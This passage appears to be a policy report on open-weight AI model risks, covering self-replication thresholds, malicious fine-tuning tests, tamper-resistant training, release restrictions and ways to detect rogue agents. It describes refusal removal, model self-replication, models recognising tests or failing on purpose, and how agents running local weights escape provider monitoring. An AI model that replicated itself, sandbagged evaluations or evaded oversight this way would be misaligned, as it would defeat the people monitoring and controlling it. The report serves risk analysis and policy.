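That difference follows from how open-weight models work, and doesn't show that releasing them has already caused a loss of control. No recorded attack has involved an AI system that spread and survived after its operator lost control of it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* provides the most relevant experimental evidence. Open-weight models copied themselves to new machines, but only against easy targets and when told to, so the experiment doesn't settle the question. But waiting for strong evidence is risky when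 a release can't be undone, and Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models, has a commercial interest in a high threshold for concern.

### Why replication no longer limits releases

Anthropic and OpenAI no longer treat autonomous replication as a threshold that can hold up a release. Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, made it a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced this trigger with a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer have to apply them automatically.

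According to the policy's record of changes, Anthropic chose the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but later concluded that replication, at the level of ability it first considered, didn't require the stronger safeguards. None of the four thresholds in the July 2026 version is specifically about replication. They cover known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with extensive access, and automated research.

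OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it listed autonomous replication as a "research category" in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The *Preparedness Framework* explains that these categories could pose risks of severe harm but don't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking, and that the company is still working out how the harm might happen and how to test for it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI continued to track hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement.

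The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that a company can't protect itself by defending only against dangers it can describe in detail, particularly in the case of replication. OpenAI has since included a related ability in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose highest loss-of-control tier covers models that can acquire resources and expand while people actively try to stop them. But the company calls most of these tiers exploratory, and they cover much more capable systems than one that can copy itself to a poorly defended server.

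The companies' decisions were easier to defend when models were bad at replication. Anthropic dropped its automatic trigger in 2024, but Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, succeeded in most of its runs in Palisade's replication experiment. Success in that experiment is still far from surviving on the internet, and Anthropic can block an agent that depends on Claude. A company about to publish a model's weights has a stronger reason to test for replication, because no provider could block the copies.

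## Can tests before release predict what attackers will do with a model?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer has to estimate what strangers could do with the model after altering it. Measuring how often the model refuses harmful requests can't provide that estimate, because it tests only the released version. OpenAI's larger downloadable model, gpt-oss-120b, scored about zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers trained away the refusals and gave it extra training in biology, it scored above the roughly 20% they estimated for human experts.

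In malicious fine-tuning, testers act as the attacker and train a model to be as dangerous as they can make it. They then measure how dangerous it has become, without releasing it.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might before deciding whether to publish it. The researchers assumed an attacker with machine-learning skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model substantially but couldn't build an equivalent one. They used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers.

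The researchers rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, and its refusal rate fell almost to zero with little effect on its general ability. For biology, they also trained it to search the web as it worked and gave it public and private sets of questions. Early experiments showed it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they added training on that skill. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are competition puzzles solved by hacking to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command line and a browser, and they blocked websites that contained solutions.

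They compared the fine-tuned model with three open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 1 point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
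| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

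The hacking training achieved little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Every model failed in all five simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues note that the original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing, and that browsing helped only 4% of the time. They attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many tries, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

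OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking. The company also found that an existing open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025.

The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates the risk that gpt-oss added, because the researchers fine-tuned only their own model, and attackers could have improved the others too. But the estimate of what gpt-oss itself could do may be too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, their harness was simple, and the hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

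METR (2025) reviewed the method under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. METR made 17 recommendations, all of which had to be feasible within 14 business days, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered six of them urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those six and part of the other, a request for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't disclose them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close the result came to stopping the release, though they can judge how hard OpenAI tried to make the model dangerous.

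METR also points out that the test did not cover attackers who start from a version of the model that someone else has retrained. A better-funded organisation, such as a biology start-up, could retrain the model heavily for honest reasons and publish the result.

### Tests of 2026 models

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar test of Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models the company released in 2026. The company's researchers fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The altered versions offered no help beyond what existing open-weight models provide. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling and reached broadly the same conclusion.

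This test was less demanding than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes removing the models' refusals but doesn't mention training them to be better at biology or hacking, and it reports its conclusions without scores. It says that matching existing models isn't enough to justify a release. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

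Governments can also test a model before its weights are public, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. They don't report doing any malicious fine-tuning, and Moonshot's hosting limited which tests they could run. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks in the tests, so refusals probably hid little of its existing skill. But the results can't show how much further training would improve it, which a well-resourced attacker would want to know.

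Tse and colleagues recommend that developers treat malicious fine-tuning as a necessary test before releasing any frontier open-weight model. For now, developers choose whether to do it, how hard to try and how much to publish.

### From test results to a release decision

A test result doesn't settle whether a developer should publish a model. Tse and colleagues, in the framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote together, propose four considerations:

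- **Deployment environment** covers where and how people will run the model, and what oversight exists there. Publishing the weights makes this very hard to predict.
- **Threat source** covers who or what might cause harm, from careless users to well-funded attackers. An open release reaches all of them at once.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model makes possible. For open weights, developers should measure what a well-resourced attacker could get from the model after fine-tuning.
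- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through good cybersecurity or checks on orders for DNA.

The first three factors determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that danger society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more danger than society can absorb, so an unacceptable model could become acceptable a year later if defences improve. The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

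| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have maliciously fine-tuned | Publish the weights with normal documentation and follow the effects as far as possible |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with protective measures | Restrict access or release in stages, for example to approved researchers first |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release and reassess |

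The green zone's condition is demanding because it covers the model an attacker could make as well as the one the developer publishes. But Tse and colleagues attach no numbers to the four considerations. They ask for an overall judgement and accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. Careful developers will find the framework a useful list of questions, but it would be hard to prove that a developer who applied it carelessly had chosen the wrong zone.

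Tse and colleagues also let developers adjust their effort to a model's marginal risk. A model that surpasses the best closed ones needs the most intensive testing and outside audits, while one well below them needs only lighter checks. Withholding a model achieves little if it only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. Zhang notes that this reasoning depends on an agreed baseline, which is often hard to establish. The added risk can look small compared with the best open-weight model an expert could fine-tune, but much larger compared with the tools most criminals use.

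### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release, because selected security partners used the model for about two weeks before the company published the weights.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai trained the model in simulated workspaces that rewarded it for finding software flaws, but its ability to exploit them grew more than its designers intended. Z.ai discovered this before release and changed its plans.

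Restricting access to selected partners matches the treatment for the yellow zone. Full publication is reserved for the green zone, which requires acceptable risk even after malicious fine-tuning. Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.3*, lists the model's scores on tests of ability but no results from the safety evaluation, so readers can't tell from it whether Z.ai tried malicious fine-tuning or why it judged that the risk had become acceptable. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model after publication.

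The delay may have helped defenders more than it changed the model. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, and Axios adds that the company offered to scan the code of other open-source projects. Early warning helps organisations that install fixes quickly but does little for others, such as the owner of the server that JadePuffer entered through a flaw whose fix had been available for more than a year.

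The licence condition described earlier lets Z.ai keep a little control after release. According to IlSoftware.it, some companies that sell access to the model must pass a security review by Z.ai if their revenue exceeds a set level. This review could identify a large host with poor safeguards.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Developers would have less need to predict what attackers will do if some safeguards survived attempts to remove them. Refusal training usually doesn't survive such attempts, so some developers filter dangerous material out of the training data.

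Tse and colleagues consider filtering training data one of the most durable defences. In the studies they cite, models trained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than models that developers had tried to make safe after training, and performed just as well on unrelated tasks. Thinking Machines suggests that filtering may suit biology because much of the relevant knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents and can't easily work out for itself.

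Casper and colleagues find that removing data about whole fields of science or engineering seems to work better than removing data about narrow topics or about general behaviour, such as toxic language.

The disappointing result with gpt-oss came from mild filtering, in which OpenAI removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology sources. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. They expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but the two did about equally well. Half the data may still be enough for a model to learn the same facts. The researchers saw a possible benefit in that attackers might also gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology data, but the researchers did not rule out gains from putting back the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

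Even after thorough filtering, an operator can give the model the missing documents or let it find them with a search tool, and the model can use them without retraining. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other defences. Filtering should help most against people who don't know which documents they need and least against experts who already have them. A model that reasons well might also work out some of the missing knowledge itself.

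Developers still don't know how well filtering works at the largest scale. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* asks whether filters can catch enough dangerous material without discarding a lot of ordinary science, and whether they can detect dangerous material that has been reworded. It also asks whether filtering reduces the practical help that a fine-tuned model could give an attacker, which low scores on knowledge tests don't prove.

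### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers accept that a model will contain dangerous knowledge and try to make malicious fine-tuning fail. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fifteen such defences and found two main strategies. One tries to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, for example by making its refusals hold up under small changes to the weights. The other allows the harmful training but makes it damage the model's general ability, leaving the attacker with a model that complies with harmful requests but is useless.

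Several defences simulate an attack during training. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

L(θ) + λ × R(θ′)

L(θ) is low when the released model is both safe and useful. θ′ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and R(θ′) is high if that attack succeeds. λ sets how much the developer values resisting attacks relative to the model's ordinary behaviour. The weak point is θ′, because the developer has to simulate an attack of limited length, often just one training step, while a real attacker can keep training.

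To test whether this mattered, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to each of four small open-weight models, then fine-tuned every defended model with three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. They repeated this at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one model, at the fastest training speed, the defended versions ended up almost exactly as harmful as the undefended one.

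One defence kept one model's harmfulness low throughout, and some models became harmful only by losing general ability, which would make them less useful to an attacker. But the researchers used a fixed attack and did not adapt it to each defence, so a skilled attacker who studied the defence could probably do better.

Attempts to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge have had similar problems. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the effects of the best methods, which suggests that those methods had hidden the knowledge rather than erased it.

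*Gradient Immunity* (August 2026) proposes limiting what an attacker can change. The developer would freeze, encrypt or otherwise protect a small part of the weights that is important for safety and leave the rest open, so that honest users could still adapt the model. The proposal does not cover attackers who delete, bypass or replace the protected part, arguing that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That might deter an individual, but a professional team could do the work once and share the result with everyone.

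### Abilities that appear after release

Attackers can use harnesses and training methods that didn't exist when the developer ran its tests. GLM-5.3 shows how much later training can improve a model's ability to exploit software flaws. Z.ai made it from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. *GLM-5.3* gives Z.ai's scores for both models. On ExploitBench, the set of Chrome flaws described earlier, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On ExploitGym, a larger set of 869 exploitation tasks, the number solved within six hours rose from 39 to 130. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so another organisation with enough money and skill could in principle have trained it in a similar way.

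OpenAI's hacking training barely improved gpt-oss, while Z.ai's more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ, but the scale of training also differed greatly. OpenAI used 264 puzzles, whereas Z.ai used so many simulated workspaces that it had AI agents build some of them. A small gain in a developer's own test may therefore mean that further training would improve the model little, or that the developer didn't train it enough to find out.

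Few criminals could match Z.ai's training. But they wouldn't have to if a company did the work for ordinary commercial reasons and published the result, as in METR's example of the biology start-up.

### Small risks that add up

Marginal risk can mislead when developers release one model after another. Each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so every release can look like a small step even as the total danger grows. If each release improves a dangerous ability by a share g over the best model already available, then after n releases the ability has grown by a factor of

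(1 + g)^n

If each release improved the ability by 5%, ten releases would raise it by 63%, and twenty would multiply it by about 2.7, even though no developer would have released a model much more dangerous than the one before.

The reasoning behind each release can still be sound, because withholding a model only 5% better than one anyone can download protects almost nobody. The problem is the combined effect of many releases, which no single company controls. Wallace and colleagues defended the release of gpt-oss partly because its marginal risk was small, but warned that developers should also consider absolute risk. Otherwise, a series of modest releases could take open-weight models to high or critical levels.

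A developer can guard against this by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the abilities available to the public two years earlier. Tse and colleagues recommend regularly reviewing how much risk has built up over successive releases. Such a review might show that the next model should stay private even though it adds little risk. But a company that withheld the model would lose business to a competitor that published a similar one, so voluntary reviews may not change many decisions.

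### Models that recognise tests

Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would seem to have stronger safeguards than it does, and exploiting a loophole could make it seem more capable than it is.

Malicious fine-tuning should reduce the risk that a model hides what it can do. The testers reward the model for succeeding at dangerous tasks, so training would tend to remove any habit of failing deliberately. This may not work if the model never attempts the task properly, because the testers would have no success to reward. But attackers gain little from an ability that the model also hides from them, so for open-weight models, the limits of the testers' own methods are probably a bigger source of error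 than deliberate failure.

### Testing again and leaving a margin

Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever a developer changes a model's training data, training methods, design, tools or form of release. Under that rule, Z.ai would have had to test GLM-5.3 rather than rely on its results for GLM-5.2, even though the two share a base model. The rule doesn't bind other people who alter a downloaded copy. Someone could test the most popular altered versions posted on public sites such as Hugging Face, but not the ones that attackers keep to themselves.

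Testing a model again after its release can help defenders anticipate attacks and give the developer reason not to publish a stronger successor, but it can't bring the weights back. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can suggest only that responsibility shift to hosting platforms and others who might limit the harm.

Tse and colleagues advise developers to act on less alarming test results, which gives them a safety margin before release. But they don't say how wide the margin should be, and the few known cases differ greatly. Further training on hacking added almost nothing to gpt-oss, but it multiplied GLM-5.2's scores by 2.2 on ExploitBench and by 3.3 on ExploitGym. A margin wide enough for GLM-5.2 would have kept many models that turned out to be harmless from the researchers and businesses who use them.

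Developers could get better evidence by letting outsiders fine-tune a model on the developer's servers before releasing its weights. Thinking Machines, which sells a service of this kind, argues that the provider can then see how people try to misuse the model and cut them off. This would probably reveal methods that the developer's testers had missed. But attackers who knew the weights would soon be public would have good reason to wait for the release.

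## Would keeping model weights closed remove the threat?

Keeping model weights closed can't remove the threat, but it could slow its growth by cutting off the free supply of better models. Even if every developer stopped publishing weights now, attackers would still have the models they have already downloaded, and some would steal weights or accounts.

### The case for restricting the most capable weights

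A developer can quickly withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. At least 100 executives, security experts and academics wrote to the government to express concern about the order, according to The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026). But the shutdown would also have cut off any attacker using either model. By contrast, withdrawing published weights would have no practical effect because copies would remain online, according to Transpacifica's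 *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*

The other main argument is that attackers need only one developer to publish its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives an example. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its hosted model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Within weeks, DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common standard required DeepSeek to find out.

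Voluntary restraint becomes less reliable as more companies are able to build a dangerous model. If ten developers can build one, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping the weights private, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A rule that bound all ten would protect people much better than voluntary commitments.

Attackers use models from developers that publish their weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Ding and Anderson don't say whether the hackers ran their own copies or used a hosted service, where DeepSeek or another provider could have cut off their access.

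### Obstacles to a ban

Governments could stop developers from publishing new weights, and they could also make it illegal to possess weights that are already public. A ban on possession would be far harder to enforce. The authorities would have to search private computers for copies and impose severe penalties on people who kept them. Decades of enforcement against pirated films and music have not prevented widespread copying, and images of child sexual abuse remain available despite much harsher penalties. Effective enforcement might require something close to the constant surveillance that Bostrom imagined. A limit on new releases avoids this problem because regulators would enforce it against a small number of known companies.

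A ban on possession needs broader international support than a limit on new releases. The ban would fail if companies could run the models through subsidiaries in a country without one. A limit on new releases needs cooperation only from countries whose developers can train highly capable models. At present that mainly means China, since Transpacifica finds that Chinese companies supply nearly all up-to-date open models. An American law against publishing weights would therefore do little to reduce what attackers can download.

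Time is a problem mainly for limits on new releases, because governments would have to act within the half year by which open-weight models trail closed ones. A government that already has the legal powers can act quickly. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes a Chinese rule that requires exporters to register certain AI technologies before sending them abroad. China announced the rule on 16 October 2026, and it took effect the same day. Legislators could also agree in advance on a threshold at which limits would apply to a model.

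Leaks would weaken a limit on new releases but would not make it pointless. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked after the company shared them with outside researchers, and a company that shares its weights with nobody has fewer copies to protect. But attackers would have more reason to steal the weights if they couldn't download anything comparable. Once someone posted a stolen copy online, governments would again face the problem of policing possession of the weights.

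### Could restriction make matters worse?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves risky activity to unmonitored places. People who lose access to open-weight models might use unapproved tools, depend more on foreign cloud companies or turn to providers outside Western regulation. As evidence, Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved restricted Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million in 2024 and 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

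In both examples, people got round restrictions on things that were plentiful elsewhere. Weights that no developer publishes are different, because an attacker can obtain them only through theft or a leak. The argument is much stronger against a restriction in one country, because users could switch to another country's models. Just Security warns that an end to American open-weight development would direct the world towards Chinese models without slowing Chinese progress.

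Restricting model weights would also be unfair to countries that have no part in the threat. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors used for AI. China and the United States together had 49 regions with these processors, and all the other countries combined had 52. Most countries can't train a leading model, so open weights are one of the few ways they can run and adapt a capable model without sending their data abroad.

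Gomes also objects that users can still fine-tune a model whose weights are closed. Researchers weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's service for less than $0.20. A law that applied only to published weights wouldn't cover this kind of attack. But a provider can detect the attack and revoke the fine-tuned model, as Toh and Jain note, and it could refuse to offer fine-tuning for its most dangerous models. The objection is a good reason to regulate fine-tuning services, but it doesn't show that hosted models are as risky as downloaded ones.

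### What openness offers

Open weights have real benefits, though they are hard to measure. Toh and Jain want to keep the most capable weights closed, but they accept that open weights let people run models privately, adapt them to neglected languages, reproduce research and audit models independently. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU economy, and that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2% of national output worldwide. They acknowledge that direct evidence is limited, and neither figure is about open-weight AI.

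Open weights also give customers an alternative to a few large providers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) responds to a critic who calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in better models. The article argues that the critic misunderstands how markets create value, and that a mix of open and closed models helps defensive tools spread.

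The benefit of open-weight models most relevant to attacks is their use in defence. Pierre Stock of Mistral, a French company that publishes such models, told CNN that businesses can use them to build cyber defences suited to their own needs. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) adds that companies in sensitive industries such as finance are especially interested in them. A bank that can't send its records to an outside provider may have no way to use AI on those records except by running an open-weight model itself.

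Most of these benefits don't depend on publishing the most capable models. Students can learn from a small model, and a hospital may need only a moderately capable one to sort its notes. Cyber defence is the difficult case, because defenders need models at least as good as the attackers' and may need to run them privately. Restricting the most capable weights would therefore harm defenders more than it would harm teachers or most businesses, unless defenders could get access in some other way.

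### Options between open and closed

Developers have several options between publishing the weights and offering only a hosted service. They can release a model in stages, let approved people download it, or let researchers work with it in a sandbox (a controlled environment) without giving them the weights. Toh and Jain propose a broader system in which regulators decide who may use each kind of model. The durations in the table are rough estimates based on past cases.

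| Option | Operators it could stop | Operators it would miss | How long it could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release of weights | Everyone outside the first group of users | Anyone who waits for publication | Until publication, about two weeks for GLM-5.3 |
| Vetted downloads | People who can't obtain or fake credentials | Approved users with hostile aims, and anyone they give a copy to | Until the first leak, about a week for LLaMA |
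| Sandboxed access | Anyone who needs their own copy | Thieves who break into the host, and users who hide their purpose | As long as the host's security holds |
| Access by tier | Unapproved users of the most capable models | States that train their own models, and users of models from countries outside the system | About half a year if other developers keep publishing; longer if they stop |

All four options become much less useful once another developer publishes an equally capable model, even if the first developer restricts its own perfectly.

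#### Staged release

A staged release protects people for longer when the model stays hosted, because the protection ends on the day a developer publishes the weights. At the White House's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners in June 2026 and planned a wider release within weeks. OpenAI could keep its filters and monitoring after the wider release. Anthropic has been stricter with Mythos Preview, which it announced in April and was still limiting to selected organisations in November, according to Ding and Anderson.

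#### Vetted access and sandboxes

Özcan and colleagues suggest letting vetted users download models that exceed safety thresholds but offer clear scientific benefits. The approach is based on biomedical databases such as UK Biobank, which give data only to approved researchers who meet security standards. This would keep out most criminals and many lone individuals, but it might not stop the radicalised microbiology researcher described earlier, who has a university post and a plausible reason to ask for access. Every approved download also creates another copy that someone could leak.

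A sandbox avoids that risk because the weights stay with the host, which can also monitor what people do, but researchers can run only the experiments the host allows. Many developers already use a much weaker restriction, a licence that forbids certain uses. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models despite such a licence.

#### Access by tier

Toh and Jain propose a three-tier system. Models for learning would have open weights and deliberately limited ability. Models for exploration, meant for research and business, would have open weights at the lower end and require registration or identity checks at the upper end. The public could not download the most capable models. Only approved organisations could use them, and their use would be recorded. National AI safety institutes would administer the system, and an international body would set common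 standards.

Regulators would score each model from 1 to 3 for capability (T_C), autonomy (T_A), the seriousness of the field in which people use it (T_D), and its purpose and safety record (T_S). The highest score sets the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A model with a capability score of 2 would still go into tier 3 if it could acquire resources and start other agents on its own. Using the highest score prevents a good result in one area from hiding a danger in another. But autonomy depends partly on the harness, which an operator can replace. Regulators might put a model in tier 2 and allow its release, and an operator could then build it into an agent that belongs in tier 3.

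The system's effect would also depend on whether the top tier has a fixed boundary. Toh and Jain describe it as covering models "at or near the frontier", but they also want tests of dangerous abilities to carry the most weight. If regulators compare each model with the best one available, today's top-tier models will move down as better ones appear, and developers could then publish them, so the system would delay attackers by months. A boundary based on a fixed level of dangerous ability would last longer, but regulators would have to keep more and more models private as ordinary ones improved.

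Toh and Jain accept that weights will leak and that some developers will publish theirs anyway. They expect their system to make top models spread less often and at greater expense. They also acknowledge that the system would concentrate powerful AI in fewer hands.

### Where governments stand

#### The United States

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration considered whether to restrict open weights. According to Toh and Jain, the agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and act if they became more dangerous.

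The government has since begun to review advanced models before release, but only closed ones. An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary programme, and on 4 August officials told companies that it would not cover open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Chinese open-weight models are exempt. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that American ones are too, though officials might review them later if their abilities improve sharply.

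Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions over Chinese models are "on the table", according to Lawfare, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations have warned against broad restrictions. Tech Policy Press argues that a ban would be a terrible idea but that open-weight developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that, as of October, the US had no blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models but was restricting government purchases of them.

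Controls on computing power may have more effect on open releases than any of these measures. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has restricted overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next major model, GLM-5.5, could slip into 2027. Moonshot now puts out a major release about every six months, but the gap could grow to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Attackers and all other users would then wait longer for better models. The effect may fade as Chinese developers learn to train on domestic chips.

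#### The European Union

The EU regulates open-weight models without banning their release. Its July 2025 Code of Practice advises developers of all general-purpose models to adopt core safety measures. Özcan and colleagues explain that for open-weight models the code focuses on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, and Gomes points out that removing a model's refusals would not count as significant.

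#### China

China's position matters most because its companies supply most of the leading open-weight models. In October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Akin explains that companies would need a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, models with at least 2 trillion weights, or models that rank in the world's top ten for certain abilities. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is large enough that exporting its weights would require a licence.

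But China's proposed export controls exempt technology that is already public and make open release easy. In a statement published in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry promised almost immediate approval for companies that open-source restricted AI technology. It also proposed banning the export of tools for generating malicious code, warning that they could endanger everyone if non-state groups obtained them. The ministry has not resolved how it would treat a general-purpose model that can also write such code. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a state media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed open releases after registering under the interim rules. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the wider controls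 as a proposal.

Some Chinese companies have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models. Withholding the weights is the stronger protection, because a well-resourced operator with the weights may be able to restore those abilities through further training.

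## How can systems already in attackers' hands be found, stopped or defended against?

Limits on new releases don't affect the models attackers already have. Defenders can try to find and shut down the agents running on those models, and they can repair the systems the agents would attack.

### The traces an agent leaves

An agent needs computing power, a model, an internet connection and often money, and each of these can leave a trace. Bollinger and colleagues list 12 kinds of trace, based on published research and 14 interviews with specialists in fields such as AI security and investigation using public information. They study AI systems outside human control and exclude those that a human attacker directs. They had no confirmed case to test their methods on. Many of the traces should still apply to attackers' agents, because those agents also need processors.

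| Trace | Who can see it | Why it may not expose an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to a model provider | The provider, and companies that carry the traffic | Ordinary software sends similar requests, and an agent with a local model sends none |
| Large file transfers | Hosting companies, and the staff of a victim's network | Businesses also move large files, and some agents copy only their instructions |
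| A new model server | Anyone who searches public internet records, if the server is reachable | A server that accepts no outside connections may not appear |
| Payments | Banks, hosting companies and cryptocurrency exchanges | The sums are small, and stolen computing power costs the attacker nothing |
| Work at all hours without a break | The victim, and websites the agent uses | The operator can tell the agent to slow down |

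The interviewees had most confidence in monitoring traffic to model providers. A cybersecurity director called this "the single most reliable detection strategy available today" because agents that rely on the most capable models have to send their requests to the companies that serve them. The director said only a few companies serve such models on a large scale, since each model needs at least 8 to 16 graphics processors and some designs need 72 or more.

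That reasoning is weaker for an operator who has downloaded a model's weights. GLM-5.3, compressed to half a byte per weight, would fit on five 80-gigabyte processors, fewer than the director's minimum. An operator could buy a machine that size, or rent one from many companies, without contacting a model provider.

Even when investigators can see the traffic, they may not be able to tell whose it is. So many developers now use commercial models that a large number of requests is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, 100 of whom run attack agents. A detector that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers. Fewer than 1% of the flagged customers would be attackers. These numbers are illustrative, but any search for something rare has this problem.

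Public records can help investigators locate new model servers. They can search logs of the certificates that websites use to encrypt traffic, and records of which domain names have pointed to which internet addresses. A cluster of similar servers that appears within a few hours might be an agent copying itself or a company expanding its service. Bollinger and colleagues rate this method's feasibility as low unless regulators provide access to private data.

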